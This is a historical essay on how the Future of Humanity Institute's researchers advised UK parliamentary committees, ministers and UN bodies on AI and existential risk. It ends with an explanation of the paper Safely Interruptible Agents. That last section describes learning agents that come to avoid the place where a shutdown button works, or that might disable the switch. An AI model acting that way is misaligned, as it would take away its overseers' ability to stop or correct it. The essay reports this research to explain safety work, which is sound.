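Lord Giddens, a sociologist, then asked whether general AI was a long way off or logically impossible. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think he understands the language, but he is only following the rulebook. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. Hall called the question "quite philosophical", Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom would have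 something to say, and the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, told Bostrom to "treat this as a seminar".

Bostrom gave a fairly technical answer. In older AI programs, he said, a symbol might stand for an apple, but the program could not recognise one. A modern system learns its representation of an apple from thousands of pictures, and a robot could connect that representation to the movements needed to pick one up. He was suggesting that the symbols in such a system, unlike those in Searle's room, are tied to the world.

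Searle had already considered a reply of this kind. He argued that if the room were inside a robot, the signals from its cameras would just be more symbols for the man to shuffle. Bostrom did not need to win this argument, because a machine that understood nothing in Searle's sense might still plan well enough to be dangerous. Bostrom did not say so, or go on to discuss what might follow if machines did match human intelligence, though he was free to once the chairman handed him the question Giddens had put to Wooldridge.

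The invitation to hold a seminar shows that the peers were comfortable with Bostrom as a philosopher, but not that they rated him above the others. Clement-Jones was just as warm to Wooldridge, whom he had seen in the documentary *AlphaGo*. The computer scientists treated Bostrom as a colleague too. When he explained that researchers were trying to extract simple rules from large neural networks to make the networks easier to understand, Wooldridge said he absolutely agreed.

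### Bostrom on the long term

Bostrom came closest to his usual subject when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. Wooldridge had just argued against a general law on AI. Bostrom agreed, and added that many machine learning researchers he met at conferences wanted their work to do good. He thought it might not be too early to prepare for "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He said the transition to an era of machine intelligence would matter more than the interests of any one company or nation and should benefit everyone. He immediately reassured the committee that this did not apply to current systems and would not require a law the following year.

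Bostrom discussed who would gain from advanced AI and did not mention whether people would survive it. Anyone who had read *Superintelligence* would have known what he was referring to, but a peer who had not would probably have heard a pleasant remark about sharing the benefits of technology.

Ridley knew the rest of the argument. He declared that he had been flown to Mexico the year before to debate Bostrom, and that he had enjoyed it. He had also read FHI's written evidence, and quoted its suggestion that the government commit itself to developing AI "for the common good". He compared this with the Warnock report, which had set out ethical rules for fertility treatment in the 1980s and helped British clinics and researchers get ahead. He asked whether Britain could do the same with AI.

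Bostrom told the committee that nobody could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, but that Britain could "occupy the moral high ground", which might attract talented researchers who wanted a responsible employer. He joked that he should perhaps declare a conflict of interest, since academics like him would be among those doing the ethics. His argument about national advantage suited a committee that wanted to know how Britain could lead.

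Wooldridge described a cheap drone with a camera, a small computer and some explosive, which would fly around London until it recognised a human being and then blow up. "A smart masters student could do that", he said. He wanted countries to consider restricting such weapons as they had restricted landmines. Anyone in the room could picture this danger, unlike a hostile superintelligence, and the landmine treaty was an existing model for dealing with it.

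In his closing remarks, Bostrom recommended that the government study Canada's AI strategy, make public datasets easier to use and employ people who understood the technology. He also repeated that Britain should have a long-term vision of AI as a public good.

One reason for his restraint is that the chairman had asked about the coming decade, and Bostrom did not expect superintelligence within ten years. He may also have been restrained for tactical reasons, since a witness famous for alarming predictions might want to show that he could be practical, but nothing he said confirms this.

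He may also have relied on FHI's written evidence to make the case about long-term risk. *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary from the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, complained that the Lords had not taken his ideas seriously enough. It conceded that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" as a witness, but pointed out that his institute's submission was explicit about long-term safety and offered to help the government think about it. The concession is a little unfair to Bostrom, who did mention surveillance and weapons. Still, none of the peers asked him about the long-term argument, even though they had it in writing and he was its best-known defender.

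### Wooldridge's account of the session

Wooldridge wrote about the hearing that winter in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, an article for his department's magazine. He says he wanted to be enthusiastic but measured, and "to dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". His first main message was that recent advances were real but narrow, and that he could see no path from them to conscious machines. In the short to medium term, he worried about unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons.

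Wooldridge did not say whether the "crazier ideas" were those of Bostrom, who was sitting next to him, or someone else's. He introduced Bostrom only as a bestselling author, and the example he gave was Hollywood's conscious machines, which are not part of Bostrom's argument. Elsewhere in the article he mentioned "dire predictions" in the press by well-known commentators, who could well include Bostrom. The article is better evidence of what an eminent AI researcher thought policymakers needed to hear than of his opinion of FHI.

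Wooldridge also thought that those predictions had done as much as technical progress to interest people in AI. If so, people like Bostrom helped create the audience that Wooldridge then tried to calm down. Some journalists thought he had been too reassuring and reported his evidence as uncritical flag-waving for AI, which he denied.

### What the committee took and what it rejected

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report on 16 April 2018. In the summary, the committee listed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities" among the things its members had discussed, and said that many current hopes and fears were out of line with reality. It judged the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane", though still pressing. These included biased data, lost jobs and the power of large technology companies.

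The report gives two main grounds for setting superintelligence aside. The first is that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, for which the footnote cites only Wooldridge's written evidence. The committee defined general AI as a machine that could think like a human being in all areas, or at least simulate this convincingly. But when Ridley asked Wooldridge what he meant by the term, Wooldridge had talked about consciousness. The committee therefore applied his judgement to a broader concept than the one he had described, although his point about narrow progress also supports the broader claim.

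The other ground is that talk of superintelligence distracted people from nearer problems. The committee attributed this view to witnesses, citing the technology writer John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. It does not answer Bostrom's argument that even a small or distant chance of extinction is worth reducing, though the witnesses may have been right about where public attention was going. To answer him, the committee would have had to argue that the chance was negligible or that nothing useful could be done yet. It had no pressing reason to do either, because Bostrom, the witness best placed to make the argument at its first hearing, had not made it.

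FHI did better on other subjects. The chapter on criminal misuse credits FHI's written evidence for the point that AI could automate "spear phishing", in which a fraudster sends an email tailored to one victim. Writing these emails normally takes a lot of work, so automation could let criminals attack far more people. The committee also opened its report with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI. In it, the reader gets an email asking for bank details that is probably fake but matches their partner's style exactly. For this example, the committee cited a report on malicious uses of AI that FHI had published two months earlier with Cambridge researchers, OpenAI and others.

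The committee used the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work and named it, which is a kind of influence. It is harder to show that FHI affected the recommendations. The committee wanted funding bodies to make AI researchers explain how others might misuse their work, and it wanted the Cabinet Office to consider the risks of AI in its cyber security strategy. FHI's evidence may have helped with both, but so did security companies and a group of researchers whom the peers met in Cambridge. The Cambridge group had suggested that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished.

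The committee later urged Britain's Alan Turing Institute to learn from the Vector Institute in Toronto and similar centres, which is one of two possible traces of what Bostrom said in person. He had praised Canada's national AI strategy and the 170 million Canadian dollars behind the new Vector Institute. But Hall had also talked about Canada's success, and the committee cited a Canadian source for the strategy, so the idea may not have come from Bostrom.

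The other is the phrase "the common good". The first of the committee's five proposed ethical principles was that AI should be developed for the common good and the benefit of humanity. This closely resembles the passage Ridley had read aloud from FHI's evidence. But almost everyone said the same about AI in 2017, including companies that had never heard of FHI, so the resemblance is suggestive at most. Even if the principle came from FHI, it was no longer connected with superintelligence when it appeared in the report.

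The committee was willing to trust FHI's circle on the history of forecasting and on email fraud, but their worries about existential risk did not persuade it. The report's history of AI uses research by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which was funding FHI, to correct exaggerated accounts of how wrong early AI researchers had been.

### Bostrom's talk to parliamentarians and Bryson's reply

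Bostrom gave parliamentarians a much fuller version of his argument at a meeting of the all-party parliamentary groups for AI and for future generations, which are informal clubs of MPs and peers interested in a subject. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the APPG for Future Generations' summary of the meeting, dates it to 19 July 2017, but this is probably a year too early. One of the speakers posted her remarks in July 2018, and they thank a colleague for discussing the malicious-use report, which did not exist until February 2018. If the later date is right, the meeting came three months after the Lords report and cannot have affected it.

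Bostrom focused on the long term. He said there was a real chance that AI would surpass people in general ability within a few decades, and that the risks deserved attention even from people who thought this unlikely. He raised three problems for policymakers. The first was how to keep very capable systems under human control, and he thought failure here would almost certainly lead to harm sooner or later. The second was how to stop countries and companies from racing each other to build such systems. The third was whether people might mistreat the machines. He argued that if a laboratory mouse can have interests that count, a digital mind might too, and that nobody had worked out how to tell when one did.

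The other speakers gave the audience reasons to doubt Bostrom. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House on technology, expected AI to stay narrow and improve steadily, without an intelligence explosion. He thought people should worry less about machines seizing control than about building systems too complicated for anyone to understand. Shahar Avin, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, shared many of Bostrom's concerns but gave the parliamentarians a more definite list of places where a government could intervene: the algorithms, the hardware they run on, the data they learn from and the people who build them. He thought algorithms would be very difficult to regulate because ideas spread easily, but that hardware would be much easier.

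Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, spoke just before Bostrom, so she could not answer him in her talk and did so on her blog. In the talk, she had argued against the idea of all-powerful machines, concluding that "Omniscience is not a real threat." She reasoned that to find the best plan, a machine has to search through possible plans, and their number is the number of available actions raised to the power of the number of steps. With 100 possible actions, there are 10,000 two-step plans and a million three-step plans, and a plan of any useful length has more possibilities than any computer could check. Computing also takes time, energy and space.

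As Bryson remembers it, Bostrom replied that AI was growing exponentially in some areas and that DeepMind's Go programs had shown how to cope with having too many possibilities to search. No machine can search every possible game of Go, but the programs learned which moves were worth considering. Bryson objected that people invented Go to be fun for humans, so a method that works on it may fail on problems nobody designed. She also objected that progress in Go had been linear, according to graphs by Felten and by Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* favourably, and that people could have predicted to within a few months when a machine would beat the best players.

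Her point about games is good, and in 2018 nobody could answer it with confidence. Her point about linear progress depends on what the graphs measured, which she did not say. In the usual ratings for players of games like Go, each gain of, say, 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same amount, so a straight line on that scale means the odds are growing exponentially. She is still right that if progress is steady, people who watch it carefully should get some warning. The arithmetic limits human planners too, and Bostrom's argument only requires a machine that can plan better than they do.

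Bryson's second complaint was about who got credit for work on AI safety. She recalled Bostrom saying that people had taken the subject seriously for about five years and that a few groups at places such as Oxford and Berkeley were now working on it. "This is false and drives me insane", she wrote. Engineers had worked for decades on making software safe. She herself had finished a doctorate on engineering human-like AI systems in 2001 and published a paper at a symposium on safe learning agents in 2002.

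Bostrom and Bryson were partly talking about different things. An engineer who makes an aircraft's software safe wants it to do what its designers specified. Bostrom asked what would happen if a very capable machine did exactly that and the specification was wrong. But pursuing a badly specified goal is also a familiar kind of engineering failure, so Bryson had good reason to think the older field relevant. If Bostrom talked as though safety research had begun with his own colleagues, he was careless about other people's work, and researchers notice that quickly. The politicians in the room had no way of knowing that anything was missing. The APPG for Future Generations recorded him more generously, as saying that the control problem was at the centre of a "well-established field of academic study" that needed more money.

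Bryson used dramatic language too. She told the same audience that AI was "already producing existential threats", and gave the break-up of the European Union and NATO as examples. Neither would count as an existential risk in FHI's sense, because humanity could recover from both. A politician who heard her and then Bostrom might not have realised that they were using nearly the same phrase for dangers of very different sizes.

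The meeting again gave Bostrom access to policymakers. But all-party groups cannot require the government to respond, so even if he had convinced every MP and peer in the room, they would have had to raise the argument elsewhere.

### After the report

In 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of earlier Lords committees, returned to the inquiry in *No room for complacency*. Because such a follow-up asks what ministers have done about the original recommendations, it started from a list that the 2018 committee had drawn up with nearer-term risks in mind. In January 2023 a parliamentary committee did hear from FHI's circle about the danger of extinction, but it was the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Its report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), lists the witnesses as Osborne and Cohen, who both worked on machine learning.

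Some peers later adopted a view much closer to Bostrom's. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate by calling the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that might escape human control. In another debate three weeks later, a speaker cited Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These peers spoke for themselves, and no committee had yet withdrawn the 2018 judgement.

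## Advice on extreme risks to the UK government and the United Nations

FHI's researchers found it easier to discuss human extinction with officials when AI was one of several risks under discussion. Governments already employ people to plan for floods, epidemics and attacks. A researcher who can talk to them about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI does not first have to persuade them that superintelligence is worth discussing. FHI was giving this sort of advice three years before Bostrom appeared at the Lords AI committee, and COVID-19 greatly increased demand for it in 2020.

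### The chief scientific adviser's report, 2014

Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, published his first annual report, on innovation and risk, in November 2014. A companion volume of evidence included a chapter by two FHI philosophers, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord. Ord had also studied computer science, according to Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020). He has since written essays on AI scaling, the practice of improving AI by using more computing power.

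Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, argued that humanity has more to fear from its own inventions than from nature. They noted that humans have survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in any one century, our chance of surviving all 2,000 would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, a close ancestor that lasted 1.8 million years, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They gave the chance of survival as less than 2%. It is actually about 2.7%, but the error hardly affects the argument.

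A subtler weakness is that only a species that has survived can do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find a history of survival, however dangerous the past was. FHI researchers had already written about this bias, and Sandberg lists later work by Ord and others that tried to account for it.

We have no comparable record for dangers of our own making. Nuclear weapons had existed for less than 20 years when the Cuban missile crisis brought war close. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Beckstead and Ord doubted that humanity could survive such risks for thousands of centuries, and they expected new technologies to add risks at least as large.

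Beckstead and Ord's best evidence was about engineered diseases. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed 60% of them, including mice immune to the original. By 2003 another team had raised this to 100%. For AI, Beckstead and Ord had only opinions to rely on. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI authors, but warned against taking its numbers at face value, because people who build AI systems are not experts at forecasting how those systems will affect society.

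Beckstead and Ord then discussed a panel of about 20 leading researchers that the AAAI had brought together in 2009. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and wanted scientists to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord complained that nobody at the meeting had represented the people who were worried, and that the panel had not explained its confidence. Because the survey results conflicted with the panel's view, they concluded that the government could not rule the danger out and should include it in horizon scanning, the routine search for future problems.

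That was a modest request, but the reasoning behind it is weaker than it seems, because there are many strange dangers a government cannot rule out, and it cannot study them all. To put AI ahead of the others, an official also had to accept Bostrom's argument about the size of the stakes. Beckstead and Ord did make the danger sound more like ordinary government business by warning that AI might give "a single country" a decisive strategic advantage, whereas Bostrom had worried about the machine itself getting one.

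Walport and Claire Craig, who directed the Government Office for Science, were less enthusiastic in the main report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014). They cautioned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology might set off unforeseen events and threaten the human race, and pointed out that people had opened the box when they discovered fire. They described Beckstead and Ord's chapter as dealing with a "very narrow class of risk" for which there was little evidence, though they agreed that the government must constantly scan the horizon, which it was already doing. The Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014), which summarised the report two days after publication, highlighted the caution about the Pandora's box argument.

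The invitation and the chapter are public record, so FHI clearly had access to policymakers. But Walport and Craig noted that the chapters gave their authors' personal views, and responded with something closer to polite disagreement than endorsement.

### Bostrom at the United Nations, 2015

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke at a side event at United Nations headquarters in New York. Side events are meetings that a country or UN body arranges while the General Assembly is in session. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the 70th General Assembly, which makes it sound like a speech to the full Assembly. Georgia's mission to the UN and UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, organised the event, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). About 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

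Most of the meeting was about national plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia had been the first country to adopt one with UNICRI's help and wanted to share its experience. The physicist Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, started talking about AI nearly two hours in, according to the video timings in his *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015). Bostrom followed 20 minutes later. He told the delegates that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that people cause them (Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting*, 2015). Beckstead and Ord had made the same point to Walport.

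The organisers had more immediate worries about AI. In its account of the day, UNICRI was particularly concerned that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials. It quoted its own director and did not name Bostrom. UNICRI had already begun a programme on AI and robotics, so Bostrom's talk cannot have prompted its interest, though he may have helped the programme find an audience.

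The exaggeration came from the UN as well as Oxford. In slides about its planned AI centre in The Hague, UNICRI (2016) listed the talks by Tegmark and Bostrom under the heading "At the General Assembly". The Future of Humanity Institute had been more careful in its original notice, which said only that Bostrom had spoken at UN headquarters and briefed delegates.

### The report for Finland, 2017

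Finland's foreign ministry paid for the Global Priorities Project's report *Existential Risk* (2017), and the acknowledgements record that ministry officials advised on the work. The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to find the best ways of doing good. FHI researchers also went to Helsinki for a full-day workshop with several government agencies. FHI reported that they had further meetings at the Office of the President and with groups working on arms control and policy planning.

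The researchers had trouble finding things for diplomats to do. At another workshop for the project, participants rated possible goals and often gave lower marks to those aimed directly at existential risk, such as getting a large country to increase its stockpiles of food and fertiliser to six months' supply. The Future of Humanity Institute published this result, and thought the ratings might reflect the participants' expertise and might also show how undeveloped the ideas still were.

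John Halstead, one of the report's authors, told the student newspaper Cherwell that they wanted to suggest things diplomats could do about existential risks. His examples in *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017) were climate change, nuclear war, geoengineering, volcanoes and asteroids, but not AI. Treaties and international bodies already existed for several of these dangers, so a diplomat could at least see where to start. The authors also wanted governments to declare a duty to protect future generations, according to Oxford University.

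The report was launched at the Finnish embassy in London. The ministry's funding is good evidence that at least one government wanted FHI's advice on existential risk, but evidence that the advice changed anything is much harder to find. Sandberg lists the report among FHI's practical policy work but names no Finnish or UN decision that followed from it.

### COVID-19 and the United Nations

FHI launched Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, on 6 March 2020, about two weeks before Britain's first Covid lockdown. The institute's biosecurity researchers had already warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Sandberg, citing FHI's own figures, says its researchers then set up a forecasting project that had 10,000 users a day and provided analysis for officials in several governments. Some FHI researchers also co-wrote, with others, a widely cited paper in *Science* that estimated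 how well different government measures had slowed the virus, and this work can be checked independently.

The pandemic also embarrassed Britain's emergency planners. The government publishes a shorter version of its classified assessment of the dangers facing the country, called the National Risk Register. The last edition before the pandemic said that an emerging infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. Officials had prepared mainly for influenza, and their influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who were affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, warned that preparing only for pandemics would be another mistake, since the next disaster might be something else.

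COVID-19 gave officials good reason to ask what other dangers they were missing, a question FHI had studied for 15 years. The pandemic was much weaker evidence about the risk from AI. It showed that a government can neglect a danger after scientists have warned about it, but some warnings are wrong. The scientists who predicted a pandemic could also learn from centuries of earlier pandemics, while those warning about AI had no comparable record.

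Ord contributed to the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) 2020 Human Development Report, which came out during the COVID-19 pandemic. In UNDP's *Global Launch of the 2020 Human Development Report* (2020), the speaker said a tiny virus had humbled the human race and linked it to climate change and inequality. Ord told the Future of Humanity Institute that the UN already did a lot about individual dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, but less about existential risk as a whole. UNDP's 2021/2022 report included Ord's *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), which addressed who should manage such risks.

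Sandberg adds that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In September 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, which called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. The timing and vocabulary are consistent with Ord's influence, but Guterres had many advisers, and only FHI's own account connects Ord with his office. The two contributions to the Human Development Report, by contrast, are public.

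### Ord's three lines of defence

In January 2021 Ord sent written evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning. The committee was a sympathetic audience, as its members included Lord Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI.

In *Three lines of defence*, Ord borrowed a model that large companies use to manage risk. The people who run each part of the business manage its risks day to day. A central team checks their work and sets common standards, and independent auditors check both. In Ord's version, eight small units inside government departments would manage extreme risks day to day. A deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, with a staff of ten, would supervise them, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the system and recommend improvements.

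| Unit | Proposed home | Example of its work | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | Track AI progress and hire technical experts | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department | Get companies to screen orders for DNA | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | Plan for warming of more than 6°C | 3 | £259,000 |
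| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | Protect the grid from solar storms and attacks | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation | Fund work on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | Reform the national risk assessment | 2 | £182,000 |
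| International | Foreign Office | Seek a treaty on risks to humanity's future | 2 | £172,000 |

The whole system would have employed 48 people and cost £4.12 million a year. Ord asked for another £4.14 million a year for the first projects. He had worked out salaries, pensions and office costs from civil service pay bands, so a minister could see what they would be agreeing to. Bostrom had not given the peers anything this specific in 2017.

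Ord's summary lists the main dangers as pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear conflict and unaligned AI, in that order, but in an annex he gave AI the highest risk. He estimated that unaligned AI had about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He called these rough personal estimates. AI was also the largest item in the budget for first projects, at £2.19 million, more than half the total. A peer who read only the summary could easily have thought AI was a minor part of the plan.

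But Ord was open about his worries over AI, and the annexes explain alignment more plainly than Bostrom had in his oral evidence. If developers told a very capable system to put as much money as possible into a bank account, it might commit crimes to get it. Ord wanted the government to fund research on alignment, on making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations and on understanding their internal workings. Machine learning researchers would have recognised all three as research problems, even if they thought his 1 in 10 estimate absurd. Ord also wanted the government to give safety researchers free computing power, because universities could no longer afford enough to study the largest systems.

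Moral philosophy had a more direct role in Ord's advice to the Treasury. When officials compare a project's costs and benefits, they count future benefits for less than present ones. One reason is that people will probably be richer later. Another is that the benefits come later, which economists call pure time preference. At a rate of 0.5% a year, a benefit 200 years away would count for only about 37% of its value. Ord wanted this rate set at zero because he thought a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. Many economists and philosophers agree with him, but this is a moral judgement, so ministers could reject it without making a factual error.

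Ord told the government that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that around 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the plan cheaper, but it also meant that the small community asking for an extreme risks institute expected to help fund and staff it, and a sceptical official might have questioned who would oversee its work.

It is unclear whether Ord ever answered the committee's questions in person, and Sandberg's list of staff invited to Parliament does not show whether he did. The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021) lists the witnesses at the session on technology as Simon Beard and Stephen Cave from two research centres in Cambridge, Caroline Gorski from Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill from the Financial Times. Cassidy Nelson appeared for FHI three weeks later.

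Cave gave the peers a reason to doubt the idea of a separate AI unit. He compared AI to the steam engine, saying that a committee studying steam 200 years earlier might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. He thought it was a mistake to put AI on a chart of risks next to flooding, and wanted officials to ask how it might make several kinds of disaster more likely. That is good advice about job losses or disinformation, which affect many departments at once. It works less well for losing control of an AI system, the danger that worried Ord most, because a department that looks only for new causes of familiar disasters may never consider it.

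### What the committee and the government adopted

In December 2021 the committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. This was close to Ord's plan for a senior official with a central office, though it did not include his eight departmental units. But banks and large companies already had chief risk officers, as Ord himself had noted, so the peers could have arrived at the idea without him.

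The government was more cautious. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, it announced a new Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and left departments in charge of the risks in their own areas. It also promised to tell Parliament each year how prepared the country was. Ord had wanted someone senior enough to force departments to change and independent enough to resist ministers, but a Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office had much less independence.

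Some of Ord's other proposals resemble later policy. He wanted Britain to promise never to put AI into the systems that command its nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence made a weaker commitment, that people would keep political control of those weapons however it used AI. Ord also wanted rules, backed by law if necessary, to make companies check orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. The government issued voluntary guidance on this in October 2024. Other biosecurity experts had been asking for the same checks for years.

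In one case, Parliament clearly influenced FHI. Ord complained that the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing or planned system would count, and that its definition differed from those of most other governments. The Lords AI committee had made the same complaint in 2018, in nearly the same words. Anyone who compared only Ord's evidence with later defence policy might wrongly credit FHI with the idea.

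### *Future Proof* and two ministers

Ord and ten others also wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. His co-authors included Nelson and Gregory Lewis of FHI, and Hilton, whose criticism of the national risk assessment Ord had included in his evidence. The report covered AI, biosecurity and the way government manages risk, and recommended much the same programme as Ord's evidence. Officials who read both documents were therefore getting advice from the same small group.

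Sandberg says that the Paymaster General, Penny Mordaunt, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech. The Cambridge centre quoted her praising FHI, but the quotation does not mention the report, so Sandberg is the only source for the favourable mention.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson drew on Ord's work in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021. He said that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans have existed for about 200,000, which he compared to being 16 in a human life. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Ord's words therefore reached the Assembly itself, which Bostrom's side event had not.

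But Johnson was talking about climate change. Britain was about to host the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, and he wanted other countries to cut their emissions, give up coal and help poorer nations pay for the change. He applied Ord's comparison between humanity and a reckless teenager to a danger that Ord considered about 100 times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Johnson could use the comparison as rhetoric without accepting Ord's ranking of the risks.

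### The National AI Strategy, 2021

On the day of Johnson's speech, the government published its National AI Strategy. Most of it is about investment, skills and helping businesses to use AI, but in a short passage on safety the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Three years earlier the Lords AI committee had set superintelligence aside as a distraction, but ministers had now adopted the concern and vocabulary of FHI and its allies.

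The practical promises in the passage are also close to Ord's evidence from eight months earlier. He had asked the government to track progress in AI, bring in more technical experts and provide computing power for safety research. In the strategy, the government promised to monitor progress more precisely and to assess long-term risks, including by examining its own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. It also planned to consult leading researchers about how to prevent catastrophic risks. It did not set up the AI unit Ord had proposed or commit the money he had asked for.

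This is the best evidence that FHI's advice on extreme risks had reached AI policy by 2021, but it is circumstantial. Ord was not the only person making these recommendations. Russell had been making the case about alignment in public for years, and DeepMind, which had its own safety researchers, was based in London. Sandberg says that several junior FHI researchers were seconded to government to advise on technology policy, but he does not say whether any of them worked on the strategy.

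## The institute's papers and surveys for machine learning researchers

While Ord and others were advising governments, some of FHI's members were trying to win over the researchers who build AI. They published papers at AI conferences, partly in reply to practitioners' doubts, and Sandberg thinks these papers helped make AI safety a credible technical field. Surveys of researchers suggest that the subject became more respectable. FHI's contribution to that change is harder to judge, because its most useful papers had co-authors elsewhere and many readers did not connect them with the institute.

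The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had been producing technical work for years, but much of it never reached a conference. According to its *Archived Papers* page, some reports were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. Stuart Armstrong wrote one of these in 2010, about making an AI indifferent to an event that it might otherwise try to prevent or bring about. He took a version to a workshop on AI and ethics in 2015. A year later, he and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind proved theorems about a closely related problem in learning methods that researchers already used, and presented them at the UAI conference.

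### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, because the boxes outside matter more. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A box outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its own off switch might also learn to disable it, because shutdowns reduce its reward.

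Orseau and Armstrong began by redefining an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's instructions, rather than part of its surroundings like the rain. When someone presses the button, the robot follows the new instructions as if it had chosen to. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

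Whether an agent gets there depends on how it learns. The two standard methods in the paper, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and both revise it after every step:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward just earned + γ × estimated value of the next action)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, "the next action" means the best one available, whether or not the agent takes it. If someone stops the robot just after it goes outside, Q-learning still counts the box it could have carried in toward the value of going outside. In Sarsa, "the next action" means whatever the robot actually does next, so being shut down at that point lowers the estimated value of going outside.

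Q-learning was therefore already safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the program updates using the value of an action the agent might normally have taken.

They also give a small example of an agent with two states. In state 1 it can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or move to state 2 and earn 1 for the move and for every step after that. People can interrupt it only in state 2, where an interruption earns it nothing and sends it back to state 1. Each reward counts for half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5).

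- If nobody interrupts, moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.
- Staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- If an interruption happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75.

An agent that counts the interruptions stays in state 1, because staying has a value of 1.8 and moving has a value of 1.75. It has learned to avoid the only place where the button works, without tampering with the button. An agent that uses Q-learning eventually compares 2 for moving with 1.8 for staying, so it moves.

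The proof holds only if the agent sometimes ignores the button, though less and less often as it learns, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place could never find out what lay beyond it. On one schedule that the paper permits, the chance of ignoring the button after *t* steps can be as high as 1/log *t*, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A designer could choose a lower figure, but the agent would then explore less and probably learn more slowly. Indifference to being stopped also has a drawback, since the warehouse robot will keep going out into the rain.

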